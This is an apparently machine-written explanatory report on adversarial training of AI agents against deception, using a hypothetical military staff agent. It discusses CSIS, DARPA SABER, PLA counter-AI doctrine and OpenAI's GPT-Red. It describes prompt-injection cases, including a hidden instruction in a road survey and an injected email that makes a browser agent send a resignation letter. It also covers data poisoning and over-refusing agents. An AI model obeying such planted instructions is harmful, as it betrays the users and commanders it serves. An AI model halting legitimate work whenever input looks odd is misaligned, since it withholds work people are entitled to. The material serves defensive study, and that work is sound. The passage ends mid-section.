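# Training AI agents to detect and resist deception and manipulation by an adversary

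## How AI agents are deceived and what adversarial training does

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs designed to make it fail, so that it becomes more reliable. Researchers developed the method on image recognition in the 2010s. AI companies now apply it to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, reading documents, searching the web and operating software. Agents take in a lot of material written by strangers, some of whom want to mislead them. These people can plant false information, hide instructions in a web page, or offer plausible but wrong arguments.

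Armed forces have a particular interest in the problem because they have long tried to mislead enemy headquarters. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, describe AI that fuses intelligence, refines threat assessments and recommends actions to a commander. Agents that do this work are called staff agents. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed training them against an adversary's deception.

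### One staff agent, four attacks

Suppose a staff agent serves a brigade defending a river with a northern and a southern crossing. The brigade's single reserve can cover only one crossing. The enemy intends to cross in the north and wants the reserve in the south.

In the morning, an intelligence office passes on a message from an informant who works for the enemy. The informant falsely reports that the enemy's bridging equipment is on the southern road.

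A few hours later, a drone photographs forty vehicles near the southern crossing, most of them inflatable. The U.S. Army's field manual on deception, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), calls this a display. The drone works properly and the picture is authentic, but it is a mistake to infer from the picture that everything shaped like a tank is a tank.

In the afternoon the agent opens a civilian survey of local roads. Somebody has added an instruction that a human reader would not notice, telling any AI system that reads the file to leave the northern road out of its summary. This is indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads and meant to redirect it from its user's task. According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attack is possible because language models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions apart from the data they process.

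An allied logistics agent sends an argument that the enemy lacks the fuel to sustain a northern crossing. Every figure in it is correct, but it omits a fuel depot that the enemy has kept out of the agent's records, so its conclusion is wrong.

All four push the staff agent towards the same bad recommendation, and the commander may never see the originals. The Army manual defines a conduit as a pathway by which information reaches a decision maker, and a filter as any point on the way that combines, condenses or slants the information. By this definition, a staff agent is a filter. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes a class of attack that exploits this role. A compromised agent gives its human supervisor misleading, technical-sounding summaries, and the attack relies on people's tendency to trust what a machine tells them.

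### Attacks on beliefs and attacks on instructions

Deception means causing a target to hold a false belief in order to gain from what it then does. The second half of the definition matters to soldiers. By the U.S. Army manual's account, a plan that only makes the enemy believe something has no value until the belief leads to a particular action or failure to act. (An agent's "belief" need not be anything mysterious: it is whatever the agent treats as true when it plans.)

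Manipulation is harder to define than deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups philosophers' accounts into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each family misses clear cases. The trickery account misses nagging, for instance, and the pressure account misses some misdirection. For AI agents, a broad working definition is more useful: steering a target's behaviour by means other than good reasons, including planted instructions and social pressure. Deception and manipulation overlap in cases like the logistics agent's argument, which offers what the philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the encyclopedia, calls "bad reasons, disguised as good".

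The false report and the decoy target what the staff agent believes. The hidden text in the road survey targets its instructions, so the agent could have an accurate picture of the river and still leave the northern road out of its summary. The fuel argument targets the agent's reasoning from evidence to conclusion.

This difference determines which kinds of defence are available. An agent can resist planted instructions without judging whether anything is true, by following the rule that a document has no authority to give orders. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this rule, an instruction hierarchy in which system messages, developers, users and tool outputs have descending levels of privilege and the model follows the higher level when they conflict. No such rule covers the informant's message or the photograph. The agent's job requires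 it to revise its beliefs in response to reports, so it has to judge how far to trust each one.

Planted evidence harms agents' performance even when it contains no instructions. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) added traps such as fake results and decoy addresses to web-security puzzles while leaving the true solution in place. Some traps contained instructions, and others contained only misleading evidence. Some models failed puzzles they had previously solved. Agents that still found the answer typically used about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. The traps were fixed in advance and the agents had no warning, so the experiment measures how easily agents are misled by default. It does not show how much harm an attacker could do at most, or how well a wary agent could resist.

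Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tested beliefs more directly by giving five models claims to check along with ten retrieved passages, some of them poisoned. Without poisoning, the models' verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time. One poisoned passage in ten raised the figure to 40.2%, three raised it to 55.8%, and five added little more. Plain news-agency prose misled the models more often than prose full of citations and statistics. All five models date from 2024, so current ones may well have lower error rates. Still, the early plateau means an adversary would not need to control most of what an agent reads.

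Recognising deception and resisting it are separate abilities. An agent recognises deception when it can identify a message as probably false or find an instruction planted in a file. It resists deception when its recommendation is the same as it would have been without the attack. A staff agent might note that the southern column looks staged but still recommend moving the reserve, because the sighting is the most recent item in its file. It might also ignore the text in the road survey without identifying it as an attack, because it takes orders only from the commander. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models spotted inconsistencies in their tools' output when prompted to look for them, and they suspect that ordinary training discourages models from questioning the information they are given.

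### Learning from rewards

Most recent work on the problem trains agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model gives the attempt a score called the reward. The model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) are then updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less so. This requires a way to score attempts, but nobody has to write out the right answer. A common version, which He and colleagues describe, compares a group of attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, suppose an attacking model writes eight injections, and the two that work earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure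 about −0.6, and the update makes the two successful injections more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from the round.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a practical method of adversarial training. Earlier work had shown that small changes to a picture could make an image classifier misread it with high confidence, but finding those changes was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues found them in one step, by moving every pixel the same small amount in whichever direction increased the network's error. This was fast enough to repeat throughout training. They trained a network on handwritten digits, giving equal weight to ordinary and altered images and recomputing the alterations as the network changed. Its error rate on altered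 digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on those it still misclassified was 81.4%. They suggested that the procedure could be seen as learning to play "an adversarial game".

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that game down:

$$W(\theta, x, y) \;=\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

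is the attacker's half, and the defender's half is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

Here *x* is an input, such as a picture, and *y* is its correct label. Both come from a distribution 𝒟 of examples, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. The model has parameters *θ*, and the loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each example, the attacker adds the change *δ* that makes the loss largest, chosen from the set 𝒮 of permitted changes, and *W* is the resulting loss. This is the inner maximum, because it is inside the defender's average. The defender then looks for the parameters that minimize the average of *W*, which is the outer minimum.

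Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, an algorithm improves its attack on each image over many small steps, bringing the change back inside 𝒮 whenever it falls outside, and then updates the network on the altered batch. Mądry and colleagues' best networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs against the strongest attacks they tried. The networks also had to be much larger than ordinary classification required.

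The formula offers a guarantee that if the loss is small for every change in 𝒮, then no attack in 𝒮 works. The guarantee covers only attacks in 𝒮, however, and 𝒮 is hard to specify for agents. With images it is easy to state, for example "no pixel changes by more than this much". For the staff agent, *x* is the day's task and its files, *δ* is whatever the enemy slips into them, and *y* is the work a well-informed agent would have produced. 𝒮 is then every message, decoy, document and argument the enemy could devise. A designer can limit where the enemy writes, for example to the road survey and not the commander's orders, but cannot list everything it might write there. The inner maximum is also harder to compute. Goodfellow's shortcut requires knowing how the error responds to tiny changes in the input, and He and colleagues note that such methods do not carry over directly to an agent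 that alternates between writing text and calling tools. Training therefore needs another way to approximate the attacker's best choice.

### From fixed attacks to a learning opponent

The easiest stand-in for 𝒮 to obtain is a collection of attacks that people or models have already written. These attacks are static, meaning they do not change in response to the defender. Wallace and colleagues moved on from such collections because they are small, models quickly overfit to the patterns in them, and adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after watching how the defender responds, still get through.

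A learning attacker takes the place of the list. Write *φ* for the parameters of an attacking model, which reads the task *x* and composes an attack *a*. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; a\sim\pi_{\phi}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[L(\theta, x, a)\right]$$

where *π* with the subscript *φ* is the attacker's habit of writing some attacks more often than others. The maximum now runs over ways of attacking in general, so what the attacker picks up on one task it can use on the next. When both sides learn at the same time the procedure is a form of self-play, a term that also covers a model playing against copies of itself. In each round of Wallace and colleagues' version, the attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one, a check throws out attacks that a real adversary could not have made, the defender carries on with its task from the point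 of attack, and both models update on their rewards.

The rewards do not quite match the min-max formula, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. Wallace and colleagues reward the attacker for causing a failure, and the defender for both resisting the attack and finishing its original task. If the defender simply stops work, neither side gets a reward.

Game theory has terms for where two learners might end up. In the river example, suppose the decoys are now perfect, so the staff agent can't use the photographs to tell which column is real. An unopposed crossing is worth 3 to the enemy in the north and 1 in the south. If the reserve is waiting at the crossing, the enemy gets 0. The brigade loses whatever the enemy gains.

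| | Reserve in the north | Reserve in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy crosses in the north | 0 | 3 |
| Enemy crosses in the south | 1 | 0 |

An enemy can exploit any fixed choice. If the reserve always waits in the north, it loses 1 every time the enemy goes south. Suppose the staff agent instead recommends the north at random with probability ¾. An enemy crossing in the north then gains 3 × ¼ = 0.75 on average, and an enemy crossing in the south gains 1 × ¾ = 0.75, so neither crossing is better for the enemy. By the same reasoning, the enemy should cross in the north with probability ¼. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

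Exploitability measures how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy than against equilibrium play. Always defending the north has an exploitability of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, because the enemy can gain 1 by crossing in the south. Tossing a fair coin is worse, because the enemy can cross in the north every time for an average of 1.5, which makes the exploitability 0.75. Low exploitability limits what an opponent can gain, but it does not necessarily let the defender benefit from an opponent's mistakes. Against an enemy that always crosses in the south, the equilibrium strategy still loses 0.75 per crossing on average, while a defender that noticed the habit would lose nothing.

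Self-play can also cycle in the same game. If the attacker goes south, a defender that trains only against the latest attacker learns to guard the south. The attacker then learns to go north, and the defender follows and forgets how to guard the south. One remedy is to train against an opponent population, a set of different opponents that are either stored or trained simultaneously, so that the learner does not adapt to only one.

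So far, each crossing has been independent of the last. In a repeated game, the two sides remember earlier rounds, so an adversary can be honest for a while to build trust before lying. The Army manual gives the example of Britain's double agents in the Second World War, whom the British held back from use against Germany until the Normandy invasion, when a lie would be most useful. In the manual's other example, repeated false alarms made a real threat harder to recognise. Egypt mobilised its reservists twenty-three times before it attacked Israel in 1973, and a source who had repeatedly given dates for the war was not believed when he finally gave the right one. Self-play does not teach models to use or resist these tactics if every round starts with a blank memory. Even over a million rounds, the attacker has no reason to build trust, and the defender never meets an opponent that has.

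### Most alarms are false

Suppose the brigade gives its staff agent a detector for planted reports, and 20 of every 1,000 reports (2%) are planted. The detector catches 18 of those (90%) but also flags 49 of the 980 honest reports (5%). Only 18 of the 67 flagged reports, about 27%, are planted.

In general, if a share *p* of reports is planted and the detector flags a share *c* of the planted ones and *f* of the honest ones, the share of flags that are correct (the detector's precision) is

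$$\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}$$

With the catch rate held at 90%, it moves a great deal:

| Reports that are planted | Honest reports flagged | Flagged reports that are planted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 82% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

The first, third and last rows describe the same detector. Computer security researchers have long known this arithmetic, which *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits to a researcher named Axelsson. The paper also cites measurements from a working security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks.

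Detectors built for AI agents can also raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that, given one hijacked run and one clean run, ranks the hijacked run as more suspicious 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs and an alarm threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. About 24% of a better detector's alerts were correct, but it caught only 68% of attacks. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a prompt-injection detector ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly, but its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, fell from 89% when one input in ten was an attack to 7% when one in a thousand was.

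Reducing false alarms would help most. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one interaction in a thousand is an attack. Cutting the share of honest interactions wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% raises the defence's precision, the share of flagged interactions that are attacks, from 8.3% to 47.4%. The paper also suggests checking only at high-value decisions, where attacks are more likely. For the staff agent, that could mean a second drone flight before the reserve moves, but no extra check on the morning's weather report.

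### Why trusting nothing also loses

An agent could avoid deception by disbelieving everything, but it would also reject true information. If the brigade's agent discards every flagged report, it removes 49 truths along with 18 lies, and one of those truths may be the only sighting of the northern column. In early 1940, a lost German aircraft came down near Malines in Belgium. The officers aboard were carrying the attack plans for Holland and Belgium, which they tried and failed to burn. According to the Army manual, the Belgian authorities took the papers for a deception because they thought the Germans could not be careless enough to let real plans fall into Allied hands.

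An adversary may also want to create doubt. The manual describes a type of deception that increases ambiguity by giving the target several plausible stories, so that it delays, scatters its forces or does nothing. It recommends this against indecisive, risk-averse commanders, and a staff agent that training has made suspicious of every input would fit that description fairly well. Models can also doubt the wrong claims. When Zhan and colleagues hedged true claims with wording such as "results suggest", models got 14.5% of them wrong, against 6.8% when the same claims were worded confidently. Hedging made false claims no easier to catch. An adversary could therefore make an agent more likely to reject a true report by hedging its wording.

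For this reason, the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the attacker gets the outcome it wanted, cannot be the only score. Llama-3, one of the models Zhan and colleagues tested, rarely fell into a trap made of fake citations, but it had hardly used its tools. It engaged properly with the citations in only 8 runs, and fell into the trap in 7 of them. He and colleagues therefore also ask for two other measures. Utility under attack is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still completes its legitimate task, and benign utility is the same share when there is no attack. An agent that halts at the first odd sentence has an attack success rate of zero, but its utility under attack is also zero. He and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can produce such an agent when it gives one score to a whole run, because the score does not show which step went wrong and refusing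 whenever the data looks suspicious is an easy way to stop losing.

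## The 2025 proposal to train military staff agents against deception

Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) proposed training staff agents against deception in one bullet point of a long report for the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The report is mainly about how an army should organise a headquarters once AI agents do much of the staff work. Most armed forces still divide a staff into sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and so on, a system that dates back to Napoleon. Jensen and Strohmeyer consider it too large and too slow. They want smaller staffs whose agents draft and revise plans within minutes, and they evaluate every design against one opponent, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA).

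### Three staff designs and where false data gets in

The Networked Staff keeps the existing sections and gives each one its own agent. A small human team in each section reviews its agent's work, but the agents also pass work directly to one another. For example, the intelligence agent's estimate of the enemy's plans goes straight to the agent for fires (artillery and missile strikes), which picks target areas and checks them against the ammunition in stock. In the river example, the informant's lie about the bridging equipment would enter through the intelligence agent. By the time it reached the fires agent, it could look like a settled estimate, without the doubts attached to an informant's word. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect the PLA to inject false intelligence into these shared flows, and they warn that every extra link gives an attacker another way in.

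In the Relational Staff, the agents work in clusters, which Jensen and Strohmeyer call "netdoms", a term from the sociologist Harrison White. Each cluster contains agents for all the staff functions and can run a whole planning cycle in seconds. A human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the clusters' plans and chooses between them. The commander might ask one cluster for a plan to defend the area and another for a plan to attack early and disrupt the enemy, or have one cluster look for flaws in another's plan. Rival plans offer some protection against deception if the clusters rely on different evidence. If two clusters use the same doctored road survey, their agreement is no more reliable than one cluster's opinion. The design also makes the switcher a target. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest that the PLA could aim tailored information operations at switchers, or even blackmail or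 assassinate them before a war.

In the Adaptive Staff, a small human staff works with a planning agent, and operations agents check the plan against supplies, unit readiness and the enemy's likely routes. The planning agent keeps revising the plan in response to their corrections, so false data can affect the plan more than once. If a fake column in the south changes the plan, the new plan may send more drones south, where they photograph more decoys. Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise this danger and ask for checks on incoming data and explicit rules for how much feedback is enough to trigger action.

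An adversary could also attack all three designs through their training data. The report recommends retraining agents within weeks of every major exercise, using data from the exercise and from simulations. An adversary who slipped false examples into that data could distort an agent's judgement long before a battle, without needing to send it anything suspicious during the battle. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) to work out how to stop hostile bots from poisoning the agents' data.

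### What the recommendation asks for

The bullet point is part of the fourth of five recommendations, on surviving the PLA's attacks on the networks that hold an opposing force together. The first part of that recommendation covers familiar security measures: backup communications, tools for detecting deception, and networks divided so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. In the second part, Jensen and Strohmeyer tell the Defense Department to "train AI models using adversarial learning techniques" so that the models can "identify and counteract PLA efforts to deceive and manipulate an agentic staff". They add that this training should extend to the campaign of learning they propose elsewhere in the report, and to its iterated games for designing an agentic staff and learning to fight with one.

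The goal is well chosen, because "identify and counteract" covers both recognising and resisting an attack, and "deceive and manipulate" covers planted instructions as well as false reports. But the report gives no method. "Adversarial learning" could mean showing a model a list of old tricks or training it for months against an opponent that also learns. Jensen and Strohmeyer do not say who would write the attacks, which attacks the training should cover, or how to score the agent's response, and they do not mention false alarms.

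The report's first recommendation is a multiyear series of wargames in which different staff designs face the same threat scenarios. It would build on the Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE), an existing Defense Department programme that develops prototypes with feedback from users. "Iterated" here seems to mean that the designers use what they learn from each game to improve the staff before the next. Jensen and Strohmeyer do not say whether the players would also remember earlier games. Without that memory, the agents would learn nothing about an adversary that builds trust before it lies.

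### What the scores measure

The researchers could not test any of the three kinds of staff because none existed. They collected more than 200 texts on sociology, the history of military staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine, and made them searchable by language models. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same series of prompts. The models had to show that they understood each of three sociologists, describe a hypothetical staff based on each one's ideas, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would perform against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a "joint firepower strike" on high-value targets such as headquarters and supply hubs, and a landing. In winter 2024, experienced officers discussed the results in three workshops of about ten officers each. The models also gave each design 90 scores.

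| Average score | Adaptive | Relational | Networked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 4.07 | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Firepower strike | 4.40 | 3.50 | 4.10 |
| Landing | 4.23 | 4.60 | 3.30 |
| Overall, as reported | 4.39 | 3.90 | 3.59 |

The first column contains an error. The overall scores for the Relational and Networked designs are the averages of their three campaign scores, but the Adaptive design's campaign scores average 4.23, not the 4.39 listed. At 4.23, the Adaptive design would still come first, but its lead over the Relational design would shrink from 0.49 to 0.33.

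The Adaptive design also did not come first in every case. Figures in the CSIS report's appendix put the Relational design ahead by 0.37 in the landing campaign. Yet Jensen wrote in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* that the Adaptive design outperformed the alternatives "in each case", and the appendix makes a similar claim. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest that such a complicated operation may benefit more from human judgement and coordination. This is awkward for the report, which prefers the Adaptive design partly because it depends less on human switchers.

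A bigger problem is that the scores show only that the models consistently rate some descriptions of a staff above others. More runs wouldn't show how any of the staffs would fight. The report describes the differences between the designs as statistically significant, but its test treats each score as an independent observation, even though three models answered the same prompts repeatedly. The models had also helped write the descriptions they were judging. They didn't score the existing kind of staff, so the scores can't support the report's claim that small staffs produce workable options faster than today's large ones. To their credit, Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and say that the real need is for experiments.

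There is even less evidence on deception. The models predicted that the PLA would feed false data to an agentic staff, and the officers discussed those predictions. Nobody tested how a staff agent would respond to a false report or trained one to resist deception. The study therefore gives a plausible reason to worry about deception, but no evidence that adversarial training would help.

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supported the report, which recommends that the office run a large programme of experiments building on GIDE, a series Strohmeyer used to direct there. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, an AI company, and the research used Donovan, a Scale AI platform. Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose these connections, which don't make the training proposal wrong but are a reason to want independent evidence.

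### Chinese plans for deceiving AI

The PLA's own writing about its plans supports the worry better. Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, and Tye Graham reviewed this material in a 2025 Defense One article, *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*. They describe a body of ideas called "counter-AI warfare", which treats an enemy's AI as a set of targets. In May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, divided those targets into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued for hitting all three together.

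Attacks on data change what the AI perceives. Singer and Graham report coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of a different one, and even imitate the other vehicle's engine vibration. Other methods feed junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's data. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs to exploit a model's weak points or make it run fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, so that the enemy's machines waste scarce capacity processing it.

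Adversarial training helps against these three to very different degrees. An agent might learn to notice that a column of tanks has the right heat signature but has left no tracks, or to ignore certain crafted inputs. Training cannot help an agent that has lost power or whose processors are swamped by noise. Corrupted training data is a special case, because the attack happens during the training that is meant to provide the defence.

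The PLA practiced deception against AI in an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. A force playing the enemy launched a night strike on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as artillery. According to Singer and Graham, many of the targets were decoy guns and imitated signatures of real units. The attackers revealed their positions by firing, and the exercise's controllers ruled that they had already lost more than half of their firing units.

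The account comes from the winning commander, though, and both sides belonged to the PLA. It also concerns target recognition, like most of the article's examples. Language models that read reports and draft plans are a different kind of system, and the Chinese sources that Singer and Graham cite cover them less. Still, a staff agent relies on what the targeting software reports, so a decoy that fools the software can also mislead the agent. Chinese companies also sell tools for attacking and protecting language models. Tencent, for instance, offers protection against prompt injection. Singer and Graham point out that companies also learn how to attack by making such products, even though they sell them for defence.

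The American army officers Askew and Salinas have argued that a deception must now fool the commander's AI as well as the commander. In some headquarters this makes deception harder, because people and machines have different weaknesses. An inflatable tank that fools image-recognition software may look wrong to a sergeant who knows real ones well, and an instruction hidden in a road survey to manipulate an agent does nothing to a human reader. The enemy has to fool both the commander and the agent if both examine the original material, but fooling the agent may be enough if the commander sees only its summary.

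### SABER and the attacker's half of the problem

Since the CSIS report came out, the Pentagon has moved quickly to adopt agents. In January 2026 it launched an AI strategy with seven flagship projects. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that one of these, Agent Network, develops and tests agents for battle management and decision support, starting with campaign planning. Headquarters staff already use language models in exercises. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports from an exercise in Morocco in which staff used Maven, a Pentagon system built by Palantir, to sort battlefield data. Sources told CBS that Maven's operators put their questions to Anthropic's model Claude. An officer said that one decision in the exercise took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

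The most substantial American effort to test battlefield AI against an adversary began before the report. In March 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, announced a two-year programme called SABER. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had tricked AI systems many times, but mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. Nobody knew how well the same attacks would work in the field. DARPA wanted a red team to find out by attacking autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions.

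Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, thinks earlier work focused too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other places to attack, including the surroundings, the sensors, the communication links and the data used in development. SABER's plan starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of red-team exercises against ground vehicles. The red team then repeats the process against drones, and the programme ends with a write-up of the tactics that worked.

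*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA's answers to potential bidders, gives further details. Each exercise lasts at least a week. The red team's access to the target varies so that DARPA can measure how much an attacker's success depends on inside knowledge. The exercises will test data poisoning, among other methods. DARPA will judge the red team partly by how much it degrades the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle, which is close to what matters for a staff agent.

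The same document shows that SABER is not the training that Jensen and Strohmeyer asked for. The programme covers only "discriminative" AI, meaning systems that classify or detect things, such as software that spots a vehicle in an image, so it excludes language models. It also excludes work to make the defending side more robust, although the red team will pass on what it learns. In terms of the min-max formula, SABER funds the attacker's search and leaves the defender's training to others. Bastian says the programme leaves out language models because industry is already red-teaming them. That is true of commercial products, but it does not settle who will test a model that reads informants' reports for a brigade.

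As of December 2026, SABER is under way but appears to have published no exercise results. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the first contracts came in February 2026. HigherGov (2026), which tracks government contracts, lists one with BAE Systems that is worth up to $3,888,370 and runs until January 2028, and records 51 bids. BidPulsar, another tracker, lists one with Lockheed Martin for $4,699,075. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Together, the three contracts are worth up to about $12.6 million. If the timetable ran from February, the red team should now be about two-thirds of the way through its work on ground vehicles and should start on drones in 2027.

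### Keeping officers as the main check

Some soldiers and scholars would rather rely on people. An article in Military Strategy Magazine questions whether staff agents built only on language models suit the art of war, at least in the near term. It cites an experiment at the U.S. Army War College with staff officers from U.S. Army Northern Command, in which language models could not calculate dependably, truly reason about geography, or reliably remember more text than they can take in at once. These limits may not last, since a model can use a calculator for arithmetic and mapping software for routes. While they last, they make agents easier to deceive, because an agent that misjudges distances will not notice that a reported column could not have covered the ground in the time claimed.

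Singer and Graham write that *PLA Daily* raised a similar concern about the PLA's own machines in April 2025, warning that commanders could become dependent on technology. It proposed training them by putting deceptions into simulations and wargames, so that they practise spotting and overruling bad advice from AI. Singer and Graham draw much the same lesson for the United States. They want people to keep firm control and every major exercise to mix real targets with fake ones.

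Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the U.S. Army's networks, already works in roughly this way. In October 2026 its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described a growing workforce of AI agents, with staff who check the agents' work every day and retrain them where necessary. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Eubank said that a human remained in the loop for all of the work and that the command would give agents more freedom only as they proved themselves. The advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on a training method that nobody has yet tried on staff agents.

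Jensen and Strohmeyer want agentic staffs because they are fast, but they concede that human review could slow the Networked design down. The agent's summary would look complete, so to catch the hidden instruction in the road survey, an officer would have to open the survey, notice that it included a northern road, and ask why the summary did not. That is easy enough for one document, but there may be hundreds, and an officer with three minutes to decide would not have time to check them. The report proposes audit trails, which record how an agent reached its recommendation. These would help the officer choose which documents to open, but the officer would still have to read them.

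People are also easy to deceive, which is why there is a tradition of military deception for the PLA to build on. The choice between agents and officers is not a strict one, because Jensen and Strohmeyer also want officers who can question an agent's advice and take over when networks fail. They cite the Soviet submarine commanders whose restraint helped to prevent escalation in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and doubt that a fast AI-driven staff would read such a situation as well. The disagreement is over which safeguard an army should trust when it cannot yet trust both. For now that has to be the officers, because no one has shown that a trained staff agent can withstand an enemy who is trying to fool it.

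False alarms are a problem in training officers too. The Chinese proposals would have instructors look at when and why an officer overrules a wrong algorithm. The instructors would also need to count how often an officer overrules a correct one.

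## GPT-Red: an attacker trained by self-play to make OpenAI's agents more robust

The largest published example of adversarial training for agents comes from OpenAI. The company had commercial reasons to try it, because its customers let agents read their email and browse the web, where anyone can leave instructions for an agent. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues described GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to attack its other models, and explained how they used it in training GPT-5.6.

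### The Atlas attacker

OpenAI had already tried the idea on a single product, ChatGPT Atlas. This web browser has an agent that can click and type for the user, sometimes while logged in to the user's accounts. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to plant instructions for this agent. Reinforcement learning was suitable because the attacks that worried OpenAI, such as making the agent send money, take many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it has succeeded.

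The attacker could also test drafts in a simulator, which ran the browser agent on the planted text and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. It could revise and retest a draft several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker had more information about the target than an outside attacker would.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies missing from both the company's human red-teaming and outside reports. The company then trained a new version of the agent, mainly against the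 attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It published no attack success rates from before or after the training, so it is unclear how many weaknesses the training removed. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

### What GPT-Red can change and what it can see

GPT-Red extends the method from one browser to many kinds of work. Wallace and colleagues mostly took tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models and turned them into attack scenarios by letting the attacker alter some of the material. The defender might search the web, read email and calendars, call outside software or write code in a folder of files. Because these were existing training tasks, OpenAI already had a way to score whether the defender had done its job. An army could do the same fairly easily by taking a staff exercise with a known good answer and letting an attacker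 edit one of the documents.

The threat model, which defines what an attacker can change and see, is narrow. GPT-Red can usually change one tool response (the text that a search engine or other program returns to the agent) or a few unimportant files. It cannot change privileged material, such as a user's instruction file for a coding agent. It normally sees the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. In the river example, GPT-Red would see the brigade's request for a summary of the roads, and it could rewrite part of the road survey but not the commander's orders.

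GPT-Red's goals depend on the task. In indirect injections, they include leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. GPT-Red also practises direct injections, in which the attacker writes as the user and tries to make the model break rules set by the developer, such as never revealing a secret number. Indirect injections matter more for a staff agent, since the enemy will rarely be its user.

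Some of what happened at the river falls outside this threat model. The enemy there used four channels in one day, whereas a defender that meets only one altered document never sees a lie and a decoy that support each other. Wallace and colleagues' examples of indirect goals are also all actions. GPT-Red is rewarded when the defender uploads a file or runs a program, and none of the examples rewards it just for making the defender believe a false report.

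### One round of training

In each round, the training program first chooses a task, including its conversation and files, and a defender. It then picks where the attack will go and a goal that fits the task. For a staff agent, the attack might go in a paragraph of the road survey, and the goal might be to make the agent send the brigade's plans to an outside address.

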